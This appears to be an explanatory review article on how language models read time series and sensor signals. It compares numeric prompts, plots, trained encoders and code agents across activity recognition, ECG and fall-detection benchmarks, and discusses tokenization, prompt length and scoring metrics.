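# Language models as readers of time series and sensor signals: what works, and where prompting with numbers or plots fails

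## What a signal is and how a language model can be given one

A signal, or time series, is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the acceleration of a wrist, the voltage of a heart or the temperature of a machine part. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. People increasingly give signals to these models and ask what the signals show. *Achieving Time Series Reasoning Requires Rethinking Model Design, Tasks Formulation, and Evaluation* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7 papers on time series reasoning in 2023 and more than 580 in 2025. Most current models also accept images, but a typical general model has no input for a stream of measurements, so the user must first choose how to give it the signal.

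### One window from a watch

Suppose a watch records acceleration along three axes 100 times a second, and someone asks a general model what the wearer was doing. *CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Hang and colleagues, 2024) publicly released recordings of this kind, with about 24 hours of wrist acceleration from each of 151 people in and around Oxford. The participants also wore cameras that took a photograph every 20 to 40 seconds, and annotators used the photographs to work out what each person was doing.

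The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, here 100 hertz. Each axis is a channel, and the stretch of signal that goes with one question is a window. Chan and colleagues used ten-second windows, so each holds 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 numbers, while a full day holds nearly 26 million. The length of the window limits which questions make sense. Ten seconds covers perhaps twenty steps, which is enough to recognise walking, but it is hard to tell from those steps whether someone is out for a walk or crossing the kitchen during an hour of cleaning. Even the classifiers that Chan and colleagues trained on these data mostly confused chores, standing, walking and manual work with one another.

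A language model reads text as tokens, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a number such as 0.9834 may take several. Images go through a vision encoder, a network that cuts each image into small patches and turns them into vectors the language model can process alongside text.

A task is zero-shot if the prompt contains only the question and the wearer's window, and few-shot if the prompt also contains a handful of solved cases (say, one labelled window each of walking, sitting and cycling). Some papers use "few-shot" to mean a small amount of training instead of prompting. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for fitting a model to between 5 and 50 labelled examples of each class.

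### Four ways in

The simplest way is to write the values as digits, which makes a numeric prompt. Tokenizers can split or merge digits unpredictably, so *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) keeps two decimals, drops the decimal point and puts a space between digits. The series 1.0, 20, 0.33 becomes "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3". Digits keep the values exact up to rounding, but ten seconds of data from the watch take thousands of tokens, and the model has to work out the shape of the curve from that long string.

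A plot prompt shows the signal as an image. The image preserves the overall shape, and the scale if the axes have numbers, but loses exact values and any detail too fine for its resolution. A plot 1,000 pixels wide gives each sample in the ten-second window its own column of pixels, but a plot of the whole day at that width puts 8,640 samples in each column.

Digits and plots present a signal to a model as text or an image, without training the model on signals. This is usually called cross-modal prompting. Signals can also be presented as sound. *Machine Hearing* (2026) tested seven audio language models, zero-shot, on signals beyond human hearing.

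A trained signal encoder turns measurements into vectors, as a vision encoder does with pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 59.7 million hours of smartwatch data from more than 103,000 people, paired with captions that a program generated from the data. An encoder can compress a long recording into a few vectors and keep the patterns that mattered in training, but nobody can read a vector and check which seconds of the recording produced the answer. Encoding also often loses absolute scale. *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) lists several encoder-based models that rescale each series before encoding it and pass the original range along separately. Scale matters for smartwatch data because an accelerometer at rest still registers gravity, and the steady level on each axis shows which way the wrist is pointing. Rescaling removes that clue unless the separately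 passed range restores it.

A model that can write code doesn't have to read the raw signal. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) load the series into a table in Python and ask the model to write programs that query it. A computer runs each program and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model then writes another program or answers. Every value stays available at full precision, however long the recording. But the model sees only the results of the calculations it asked for, so it misses any pattern that none of its programs measures. Rechtorík and colleagues also tried combining code with the digits in the prompt.

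Other authors divide the field a little differently. *LLaTiSA* (2026) lists text, plots and encoders as the main ways to give a model a signal. Kong and colleagues add a method that sorts values into bins and gives each bin its own symbol. This makes patterns easier to learn but loses some precision.

### Describing, classifying, forecasting, reasoning

Claims that a model "understands" time series can refer to at least four tasks. Describing the watch signal means stating what is in it, for example that it has about two swings a second, strongest on one axis, which stop abruptly after the seventh second. Classifying means choosing a label from a list, such as walking. Forecasting means producing the values that come next. Reasoning means inferring a cause or reaching a decision from the signal, for example that the wearer may have fallen and the watch should ask whether they need help.

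Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. This is clearest for forecasting, where a model can do quite well on a rhythmic signal by repeating the last cycle, without recognizing that the signal comes from moving legs. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) raised this concern when language models had begun to produce respectable forecasts. It gives the example of a freezer whose temperature slowly climbs. A good model should suggest a cause, such as a power failure or an open door, which forecasting does not require. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later supported this distinction by putting 4,125 questions to more than 30 models and finding that scores on prediction were only weakly related to scores on the other tasks.

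Kong and colleagues divide reasoning about a signal into proposing a cause for what it shows and demonstrating that the cause had that effect. Suggesting the open freezer door as a cause is easier than showing that it was the cause, which requires a comparison, such as the temperature on a day when the door stayed shut. A single window often contains no such comparison.

Papers categorize tasks differently, which makes their overall scores hard to compare. *Perceive, Solve, Reason* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) groups forecasting and classification under "solve". Yu and colleagues put prediction in its own category and score decision-making separately from reasoning. An overall score for "time series reasoning" may therefore average over largely unrelated tasks.

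### Perception and deduction

A model can give a wrong answer about a signal because it misidentifies the signal's features, a failure of perception, or because it draws the wrong conclusion from them, a failure of deduction. These terms come from *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The paper starts with the example of a claim that the intervals between heartbeats are irregular, which implies atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Anyone can check whether the intervals are irregular by measuring them in the recording, but checking whether that implies atrial fibrillation requires a medical textbook.

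In one case, the general model Claude Opus 4.5 received a plotted ECG and correctly diagnosed a heart attack, but it based the diagnosis on features that were not in the recording. It cited deep downward deflections called Q waves and QS complexes, which do point to a heart attack when present. OpenTSLM, a smaller model with a trained signal encoder, made the opposite error on a different recording. It correctly reported inverted T waves (the T wave is the small bump after each beat) but did not connect them with the patient's thickened heart muscle. Scoring only the diagnoses would mark Claude right and OpenTSLM wrong, without showing which model had read its trace correctly.

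Researchers can separate the two abilities by supplying the features in words. If the model then answers well, perception was the obstacle. *Towards Time Series Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) replaced each series with a caption written by GPT-4o, and *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) supplied findings that a separate program had measured from the ECG. The test can mislead, because a caption from another model can contain that model's mistakes, and a very complete list of findings nearly gives away the diagnosis.

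### What "general-purpose" would require

A general-purpose reader of signals would be one model that, without training for the task, handles signals from unfamiliar sensors well enough to rely on. Most successful systems do not try to meet this demanding standard. The classifiers of Chan and colleagues work for one kind of wrist sensor and a fixed list of activities. *Beyond Omni* (2026) presents UniSense, a single model that covers eight kinds of physical sensor. But UniSense was trained on all eight, so testing whether it is general-purpose would require a kind of sensor it was not trained on.

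Unfamiliar sensors are hard for reasons that have little to do with language. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that readings depend on where the device sits, on the wearer's body, and on the hardware's calibration and sampling rate. The same walk produces different numbers at the wrist and at the ankle, or on two makers' watches. Sensors also drop out in everyday use. Cai and colleagues argue that such shifts have no analogue in text or image data, which may be a little strong, since cameras differ too. But a person can usually tell what is in a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, and few people could tell what three wavy lines from an unfamiliar accelerometer show. That difficulty is also part of why labelled sensor data are scarce and expensive.

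How well a model must read a signal before people can rely on it depends on the use. An exercise diary can tolerate mistakes that would make a fall alarm useless, so a benchmark average alone is not enough to judge whether a model is reliable enough.

### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. On watch data, it can make a model look much better than it is, because people spend much of the day asleep. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) sorts one-minute windows from CAPTURE-24 into four classes, and reports that 40.1 percent of the windows are sleep. A program that always answers "sleep" gets 40.1 percent accuracy without using the signal.

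It is harder to get a good F1 score by always giving the same answer. For a given class, precision (P) is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that the model finds. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The always-sleep program has a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 1 for sleep, so its F1 is 0.57 for that class and zero for the other three. Its macro F1, the unweighted average over classes, is 0.14. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls, is 25 percent.

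That 25 percent is also the chance level, the score expected from guessing among four equally likely options. Rechtorík and colleagues give a random baseline of about 40 percent for one of their two multiple-choice benchmarks and about 29 percent for the other, so a score of 50 percent would be about 10 points better than guessing on the first and 21 points better on the second. When some classes are much more common than others, a fairer baseline for accuracy is the score from always naming the most common class. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement with the true labels and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. The always-sleep program gets a kappa of zero because its observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

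The supervised baseline, a model trained on labelled data for the one task, is at the other end. Chan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard kind of pattern detector, on ten-second windows from the watch. It reached a macro F1 of 0.716 when sorting them into four levels of physical activity, and 0.485 when sorting them into ten everyday activities. A general model that scored 0.50 would be far behind the trained network on the first task and slightly ahead of it on the second.

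Chan and colleagues' best results, 0.800 and 0.576, came from adding a statistical model of which activity tends to follow which. Those systems therefore used information from neighbouring windows, so a comparison with a language model given only one window would be unfair. The trained network also had the advantage of learning from 100 participants in the same study before it was tested on the other 51. A supervised baseline should not be treated as a ceiling, and no model here should be expected to score perfectly. Photographs were up to 40 seconds apart, so some ten-second windows contain none, and Chan and colleagues accept that annotators may sometimes have guessed.

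## Writing the signal out as numbers

The ten-second watch window holds 3,000 measurements. Whoever writes them into a prompt must choose how many to include, how to scale, round and separate them, and what to tell the model about their source. These decisions determine how long the prompt is and which features of the signal it keeps.

### From samples to a string

Resampling usually shortens the prompt most. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, evenly thins any series of more than 256 points to 256. People take about two steps a second, so the watch signal can drop from 100 samples a second to 25 and still show every step. An ECG needs a higher rate, because the main spike of a heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second, and at 25 samples a second only two or three samples would fall on it, too few to show its shape. Thinning can also cause aliasing, in which a vibration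 faster than half the new sampling rate appears as a slower one that was never in the signal. Averaging each group of four samples, rather than keeping one in four, reduces aliasing.

Rescaling removes digits that carry little information. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, an early method for forecasting from digits. LLMTime scales a series so that a chosen percentile of its values, rather than the maximum, equals 1. The few values above 1 give the model examples of numbers gaining a digit, so it can forecast values higher than any in the series so far. For reading a signal, a fixed factor is simpler. Multiplying acceleration in g (multiples of gravity) by 100 turns 0.98 into 98 and leaves the steady pull of gravity visible.

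Sensors often output more decimals than they can measure, and digits below the sensor's noise use tokens without adding information. But heavy rounding flattens small features. The bump before a heartbeat's main spike is often only 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts high, so rounding to one decimal place leaves it just one or two steps high. Rechtorík and colleagues used three decimals for one of their benchmarks and one for the other. A fixed number of decimals also makes values easier to compare. For example, writing 0.9 as 0.90 lines its digits up with those of 0.12.

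In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Time Series Feature Understanding*, Fons, Kaur and colleagues (2024) wrote the same series in several layouts, including comma-separated values, JSON, Markdown and spaced digits. Rechtorík and colleagues report that the best of these was a labelled row for each time step, such as "Date: 2020-01-01, Value: 100". Such rows suit daily data, but at 25 samples a second they would add a timestamp and two labels to every value, when a single line giving the start time and sampling rate would do. LLMTime writes "NaN" (not a number) in place of missing samples, which keeps later values in position without inventing data.

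A bare list of numbers doesn't show the units or the sampling rate. A peak every 50 samples means two peaks a second at 100 hertz, but one every two seconds at 25 hertz. *TS-Skill* therefore puts the name of the measurement, the sampling interval and the length in a header, and lets the model answer that the question can't be answered from the series. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) adds the range of values with units. *The first step is the hardest* (Spathis and Kawsar, 2023) describes an earlier health study in which this kind of context, such as a note that the numbers were intervals between heartbeats in milliseconds, improved results on almost every task.

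Put together, one axis of the watch window might begin like this:

```
Wrist acceleration, x axis, hundredths of g, 25 samples per second, 250 values
98,102,107,111,104,96,...
```

### How tokenizers split the digits

In 2023, Spathis and Kawsar ran numbers through OpenAI's public tokenizer and found that it encoded 480 as one token but 481 and 482 as two each. It split 3.14159 into "3", ".", "14" and "159". They then tried 200 rows of accelerometer data from an activity recognition dataset. The tokenizer broke timestamps and accelerations into several pieces and merged minus signs with the comma before them, which separated the direction of a reading from its size. Spathis and Kawsar argued that such input could not support meaningful inference, but their case study examined only the tokens, not a model's answers.

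For GPT-3, Gruver and colleagues removed decimal points and put spaces between digits so that each digit became its own token. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* still uses this format. The spaces made forecasts worse with LLaMA-2, whose tokenizer already split every digit.

To forecast, LLMTime had the model continue the string about 20 times and took the median at each step. Without training on the series, it came first or second by mean absolute error on each of three collections of benchmark series, against methods fitted to the task. Gruver and colleagues explained this partly by language models' tendency to repeat, which suits series with a regular cycle. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, which they attributed to its different tokenizer and probably to its training as a chat assistant. They also asked GPT-4 which of several functions had generated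 a series. It beat chance when it reasoned step by step, but was better at continuing such series than at identifying them.

The uneven splits of 2023 have gone from several major families of open models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open models and newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits, so 480, 481 and 482 are now one token each. Qwen models split every digit, as do Mistral and Gemma 2 according to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. Longer numbers still break in ways that ignore place value. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows a multi-digit tokenizer cutting 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828, 1, a point, 828, 459 and 045. For two neighbouring values from the watch, the two schemes would work like this, with bars between tokens:

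| Written as | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9834,1.0207 | 0 \| . \| 983 \| 4 \| , \| 1 \| . \| 020 \| 7 (9 tokens) | 13 tokens |
| 0.98,1.02 | 0 \| . \| 98 \| , \| 1 \| . \| 02 (7 tokens) | 9 tokens |
| 98,102 | 98 \| , \| 102 (3 tokens) | 6 tokens |

*TOKON* (2025) bases its method on the last row. It rescales a series so that each value is a single token, and reports that this cuts the token count by a factor of two to three.

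The effect of the split on accuracy is less clear. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites experiments in which models did arithmetic better with single-digit tokens. But on simple addition, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found 99 to 100 percent accuracy for three models with multi-digit tokens and 98.5 percent for one with single-digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums, splitting the question and the answer differently, and found that the course of training depended mostly on how the answer was split. If that carries over to large models, tokenization matters more for forecasting, where the model must write numbers, than for naming an activity.

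### Length

One minute of three-axis acceleration at 100 hertz is 60 × 100 × 3 = 18,000 numbers. *By My Eyes* (Yoon, Tolera and colleagues, 2024) puts that at 90,000 tokens, or five per number, which makes about 15,000 for the ten-second window. The paper estimated that using GPT-4o to sort a continuous recording into six activities, with one example of each in the prompt, would cost $450 an hour. With one-minute windows, the six examples and the minute to be classified total 630,000 tokens, about five times what GPT-4o could accept. Ten-second windows would fit, at 105,000 tokens a prompt, but both window lengths require 37.8 million tokens per hour of recording. The estimate therefore implies a price of about $12 per million tokens. Multiplying 37.8 by a model's current price per million tokens gives an updated hourly cost. Sampling at 25 hertz and writing whole numbers, as in the example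 above, would cut the ten-second window to roughly 1,500 tokens with a three-digit tokenizer.

Even when a long prompt fits, the model may not read it well. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-4o sequences of different lengths and asked it either for the mean or whether the values traced a sine wave or a sawtooth, two shapes that are easy to tell apart on a plot. They ran 30 trials of each task. Errors in the mean grew with length. Accuracy on the waves dropped markedly beyond 100 values, and at 500 it was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Thirty trials leave a margin of up to 18 points either way, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Each axis of the original watch window has 1,000 values, twice the length at which GPT-4o was nearly guessing.

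Later models had similar trouble. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as finding the position of the largest number in a list or counting the ones in a string of ones and zeros. Accuracy fell sharply as lists grew towards 512 numbers. Average accuracy over ten tasks, some with real stock and weather records, was 51.6 percent. Guessing would rarely succeed except on the shortest lists, and a few lines of code would get every list task right.

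Replacing every sixteenth separator with a line break raised the average to 69.9 percent. Sun and colleagues explain the gain through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The weights add up to one, so each extra number leaves less weight for the others, and a line break seems to help the model focus on one short stretch at a time. The change adds no tokens and improved the results of all nine models, but it worsened those of a much smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding a solved example slightly lowered the average.

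Long lists are also hard to copy. Sun and colleagues found that models reproduced lists of more than 256 decimal numbers without error only 14 percent of the time. This matters because models often copy data while they reason. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that commercial models given a few hours of half-minute readings as text repeated large parts of them and sometimes exceeded the response length limit.

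On very short lists, models from 2025 did far better. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight, including GPT-5, on lists of two to five numbers. Nearly all found extremes and sorted perfectly, and they did very well on means. All the models that did little or no reasoning first had trouble with the standard deviation, a basic measure of how vigorous a movement is. Reasoning models did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. Longer numbers can also cause errors. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made more mistakes adding two numbers as the digits increased, and most models made some by 20 digits. Watch readings have three or four digits, so the number of readings is the bigger problem. Newer models have replaced all of these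 and may cope with longer lists.

### Which operations work

Some questions are much harder than others even when the series is short. Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, set 18 tasks on 2,360 series of yearly values from line charts, covering subjects such as crime rates and national debt. Each prompt contained the series as JSON and five solved examples, and told the model to give only the answer. Calculated answers, such as sums and averages, counted as correct if they were within 5 percent. These are the scores, in percent, for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers:

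| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value in the series | 100 | 100 |
| Largest value within a range of years | 76 | 97 |
| Which of two years has the larger value | 83 | 99 |
| Local peaks (F1) | 64 | 82 |
| Sum of the series | 50 | 100 |
| Sum within a range | 48 | 90 |
| Average of the series | 74 | 100 |
| Average within a range | 30 | 23 |
| Fill a gap by linear interpolation | 90 | 100 |
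| Next value by linear regression | 26 | 56 |

Guessing would get about half of the two-year comparisons right and very few of the other questions. GPT-4o was reliable when it only had to pick out a single value, and much weaker when it had to select several values and calculate with them. Its score for local peaks is a concern for sensor work, because counting steps or heartbeats means finding peaks. Part of o1's lead probably comes from the ban on written working, which forced GPT-4o to add up whole series in one go while o1 could still reason before answering. Letting an ordinary model show its steps should therefore help.

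The scores for averaging within a range are suspicious. The strongest model, o1, averaged whole series perfectly and summed ranges correctly 90 percent of the time, yet it scored 23 percent here, below the 30 percent of Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest. Arai and colleagues blame the extra step of counting the values, and they checked ten reference answers for each task by hand, but the wording or the reference answers may still be at fault. The other drops under range limits are easier to believe. Cutting the series to the relevant range before it goes into the prompt is a simple remedy, which Arai and colleagues also suggest.

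### Features in place of raw values

Another option is to measure the signal first and give the model only the measurements. The watch prompt could include the acceleration's average (1.0 g), standard deviation (0.3 g) and frequency (1.9 swings a second). For an ECG, it could list the R–R intervals, the times between successive heartbeats. A verbal summary could replace even the measurements, for instance "a steady rhythm for seven seconds, then stillness". Either approach cuts the input from thousands of tokens to a few dozen. Ordinary software does the arithmetic that is hard for models, and anyone can check each measurement against the recording.

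Summarizing a signal as features makes the method less general, because someone has to know in advance which measurements matter and choose a new list for each new sensor or question. R–R intervals can reveal an irregular rhythm, but they contain nothing about the shape of each beat, so no model could find an inverted T wave in them. A sine wave and a sawtooth can have the same mean, standard deviation and period if their heights are chosen to match, and a model given only those three features couldn't distinguish them. Averages also hide timing, and a fall in the seventh second of a ten-second window may barely change the mean.

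Using raw digits only partly avoids that commitment, because thinning and rounding also discard information. Spathis and Kawsar noted that early studies that gave language models sensor data relied on heavy downsampling, averaging and rounding, and carefully written text around the numbers. Yoon and colleagues wanted a method for people without specialist knowledge, so they rejected hand-picked features and drew the signals as plots. The plots beat text prompts on average across nine sensing tasks.

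## Drawing the signal as a plot

A line plot turns thousands of numbers into one shape, which is how most people would choose to view the data. Whether the plot helps a language model depends on how much of that shape the drawing and the vision encoder preserve.

### How a vision encoder reads a line

The encoder shrinks the image or cuts it into tiles to match the image size it was trained on, then divides the result into a grid of square patches. InternVL2, an open model, has an encoder built for images of 448 by 448 pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a common size, such an image gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which the encoder turns into one vector that also includes the patch's position. Further layers combine the vectors, so the encoder can relate a piece of line in one patch to the pieces beside it. The language model then receives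 these vectors, often after neighbouring ones are merged to save space.

No step in this process measures the height of the line. The encoder was trained on images paired with text, and it keeps the features that were useful in that training, such as a steep rise or a repeating wave. Moving a thin line up by one pixel changes only some of the values in a patch and may barely change the vector.

Detail can also disappear earlier, when a program draws the plot. An hour of watch acceleration at 100 hertz has 360,000 samples per axis. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers 360 samples, or 3.6 seconds, which is about seven steps of walking. The program fills the column from the smallest value to the largest, so the steps merge into a solid band. The band's height still shows how vigorous the movement was, but nobody could count the steps. In a ten-second plot of the same width,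 each step spreads over about 50 columns.

The number of tokens an image takes depends on its size, not the length of the recording. GPT-4o used 85 tokens per image plus 170 for each 512-pixel tile, so a plot that fit in one tile took 255 tokens whether it showed ten seconds or a day.

### Plots against digits

Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same windows as text and as images. Their nine tasks used accelerometers, ECG electrodes, electrodes that record muscle activity, and a chest sensor for breathing. Each prompt included one labelled example of every class. The test sets had 30 windows per class, or ten for the arm movements. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network for each task on 75 percent of its data. These are the accuracies:

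| Task | Guessing | Numbers | Plot | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six everyday activities | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 21 arm movements | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Five swimming classes | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| ECG: conduction disturbance | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| ECG: heart attack | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ECG: thickened heart muscle | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
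| ECG: ST/T change | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Ten hand gestures | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Stress, from breathing | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

Plots scored higher than numbers in all nine comparisons, by an average of ten points, and used 15.8 times fewer tokens on average. Without the arm movements, the average gain would be eight points. Each ECG task had only 60 test recordings, so every score has a margin of error of up to 13 points, and none of the four ECG gaps is strong evidence on its own. The trained networks scored highest on every task, by 27 points on average.

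LLaVA-7B, a small open model, scored about as well as guessing with plots on the four tasks where Yoon and colleagues tried it, even though it has a vision encoder. Adding "let's think step-by-step" to GPT-4o's prompts barely changed its average with plots on four tasks (0.72 before, 0.71 after), but lowered its average with numbers from 0.63 to 0.48.

Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024), in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, compared plots with numbers on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. They first used artificial data to control the noise and the number of points. One task was to say whether a series was linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or periodic, where guessing gets 20 percent. Plots raised GPT-4o's median accuracy by 46 percentage points, more than doubling it, but raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's by only 4. With plots, all four models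 also got better at counting clusters of dots and at judging whether two noisy lines moved in the same direction or opposite directions, with median gains of 17 to 33 points on the line task.

The largest gain on real data came in fall detection. Each window held 15 seconds of acceleration and rotation, and the model had to choose between a fall, a near fall and everyday movement. Near falls are hard to rule out because people who trip and recover produce similar spikes. The final answer was a majority vote over sensors on the head, waist and thighs. Sensitivity is the recall for falls, and specificity is the share of other windows that a method correctly passes over. For a method that guesses, the two add up to about 1. With ten-shot prompts the results were:

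| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, numbers | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, plot | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, numbers | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plot | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Trained classifier from an earlier study | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A day contains 5,760 windows of 15 seconds, so even with a specificity of 0.95, Gemini would raise nearly 300 false alarms a day if everyday life were as confusing as the test set, which included deliberate near falls. The trained classifier would raise about 230.

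For activity recognition, Daswani and colleagues asked the models to choose among sitting, standing, walking, cycling and stairs. With five-shot prompts, plots raised the F1 score by 18 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With one-shot prompts, the gains were 3 and 20 points. On GPT-4o, the five-shot numeric prompt cost about 32 cents per question, and the plot version cost about 3 cents.

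### Where plots gave no gain

Plots did better in 38 of the 42 comparisons that Daswani and colleagues summarised. The other four involved derivatives and training loads.

In the derivative task, the model was given a function and had to pick its derivative from four options. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well with plots and digits. In a harder version, all four options were straight lines, so the answer depended on their steepness, and GPT-4o scored 17 points lower with plots than with digits when it had no solved examples. The plotting probably contributed to this, because the published code scales each image's vertical axis separately, so a line with a slope of 2 and one with a slope of 20 look the same except for the axis numbers.

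For the training loads, Gemini received 30 daily values for one person and had to classify the load as trending up or down. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7 points higher with a bar chart than with a table, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 8 points higher with the table. Daswani and colleagues had not expected plots to excel here, since 30 values fit easily in a table.

Some models also had trouble with changes in frequency. In *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, Zhou and Yu (2025) asked four models to mark the unusual stretches in artificial series of 1,000 points. The anomalies were values far out of range, disturbed points within the normal range, sudden changes in trend, and changes in a wave's frequency. The score gave partial credit for near misses. Images gave better results than digits across models and anomaly types, except that they did not help GPT-4o-mini and Gemini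 1.5 Flash find frequency changes. Zhou and Yu suggest computing the frequencies first and giving the model the result.

The appendix to *Plots Unlock* shows a similar pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified linear series 97 percent of the time from plots and 45 percent from digits, but periodic series only 45 percent of the time from plots and 87 percent from digits. Part of that reversal may be an artefact of how the noise was added. It shifted points sideways along the wave, and in the noisiest series hardly any wave remained, so a correct answer of "periodic" for one of those series can't have come from recognising a cycle.

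All of these studies relied on small problems or clean artificial data for at least some of their evidence. Zhou and Yu also tested real web traffic data and got consistent results, but concluded that they had no evidence that models understand subtle real-world anomalies. In their example, a simple threshold chosen by someone who knew the normal range worked best for out-of-range anomalies.

### Two explanations that failed

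Gruver and colleagues proposed that language models handle periodic series because they tend to repeat text, and trends because they can add and multiply. Zhou and Yu tested both ideas on anomaly detection.

One experiment tested whether models find cycles by matching repeated tokens. It added a little noise to the series, so that the curve still looked periodic but the digits no longer repeated exactly. If models relied on matching tokens, the noise should have hurt performance much more with numeric prompts than with plots. Instead, performance dropped by similar amounts with both, and the drop for numbers was often not significant.

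To test whether the models used arithmetic to find anomalies, a worked example in the prompt taught them to add without carrying, so that 678678 + 123123 came out as 791791 instead of 801801. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on five-digit sums fell from 100 to 12 percent, but anomaly detection hardly changed in any of the four models. This is good evidence that the models were not doing written sums to find anomalies. It is weaker evidence about arithmetic inside the network, because a model that follows a false rule in its answer may still be able to add correctly.

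The length of the series is a better-supported explanation for why models struggle with digits. Shortening the numeric series from 1,000 points to 300 consistently improved the results, even though it discarded information. Plots also make curvature visible. *TSRouter* (2026) describes a question about a series that began with exponential growth. Three models that read the digits called that stretch linear, probably because the first increases were so small, while three that saw the plot got the order of the trends right.

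### Choosing the kind of plot

A waveform shows the measured value over time. A spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other, and its colour shows the strength of each frequency. Engineers often use spectrograms for vibration and sound, so they seem a sensible choice for movement data too.

Yoon and colleagues automated this choice in two steps. They gave GPT-4o a description of the task and a list of 16 plotting functions from public software libraries, and it returned a shortlist. A program then plotted the data with each shortlisted function, and GPT-4o picked the most useful image. They instructed the model to judge the images and disregard prior knowledge about sensors, because it otherwise tended to follow the task description.

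The second step made a large difference for accelerometers. When GPT-4o chose from the description alone, it picked spectrograms, and accuracy was 0.34 on everyday activities, 0.05 on arm movements and 0.20 on swimming, the last two no better than guessing. Plain waveforms scored 0.70, 0.41 and 0.74. Spectrograms did worse than digits on all three tasks, so drawing a signal doesn't help if the model can't read that kind of image.

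For ECGs, GPT-4o chose a plot that cuts the recording into single heartbeats and draws them together. Average accuracy over the four ECG tasks was 0.65 with this plot and 0.56 with a plain waveform. Numeric prompts did slightly better than the plain waveform, at 0.59, but they contained measured features rather than raw digits. To keep the comparison fair, Yoon and colleagues had given them the same information as the plot, including an average heartbeat and the positions of the peaks. The heartbeat plot's higher accuracy is partly due to the software that found the heartbeats. The plot also hides the intervals between beats, so it would be a poor choice for detecting an irregular rhythm.

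Drawing a plain waveform for all nine tasks would have averaged 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the automatic choice and 0.49 for numbers, so the waveform is a reasonable default.

Plotting a signal over time fails when the answer lies in its frequencies. *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (Liu, Liu and Prakash, 2025) introduced TimerBed, a set of six classification tasks, and VL-Time, a method of prompting with plots. In VL-Time, the model first decides whether to plot the task's signals over time or by frequency, and lists clues to look for. It then receives each plot and those clues. One task was to detect right whales in underwater recordings by their short, rising call. GPT-4o scored 50 percent when given the recordings as digits, no better than guessing, and 70 percent with VL-Time. Without the planning step, GPT-4o received ordinary plots of the signals over time, and its accuracy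 fell back to near guessing.

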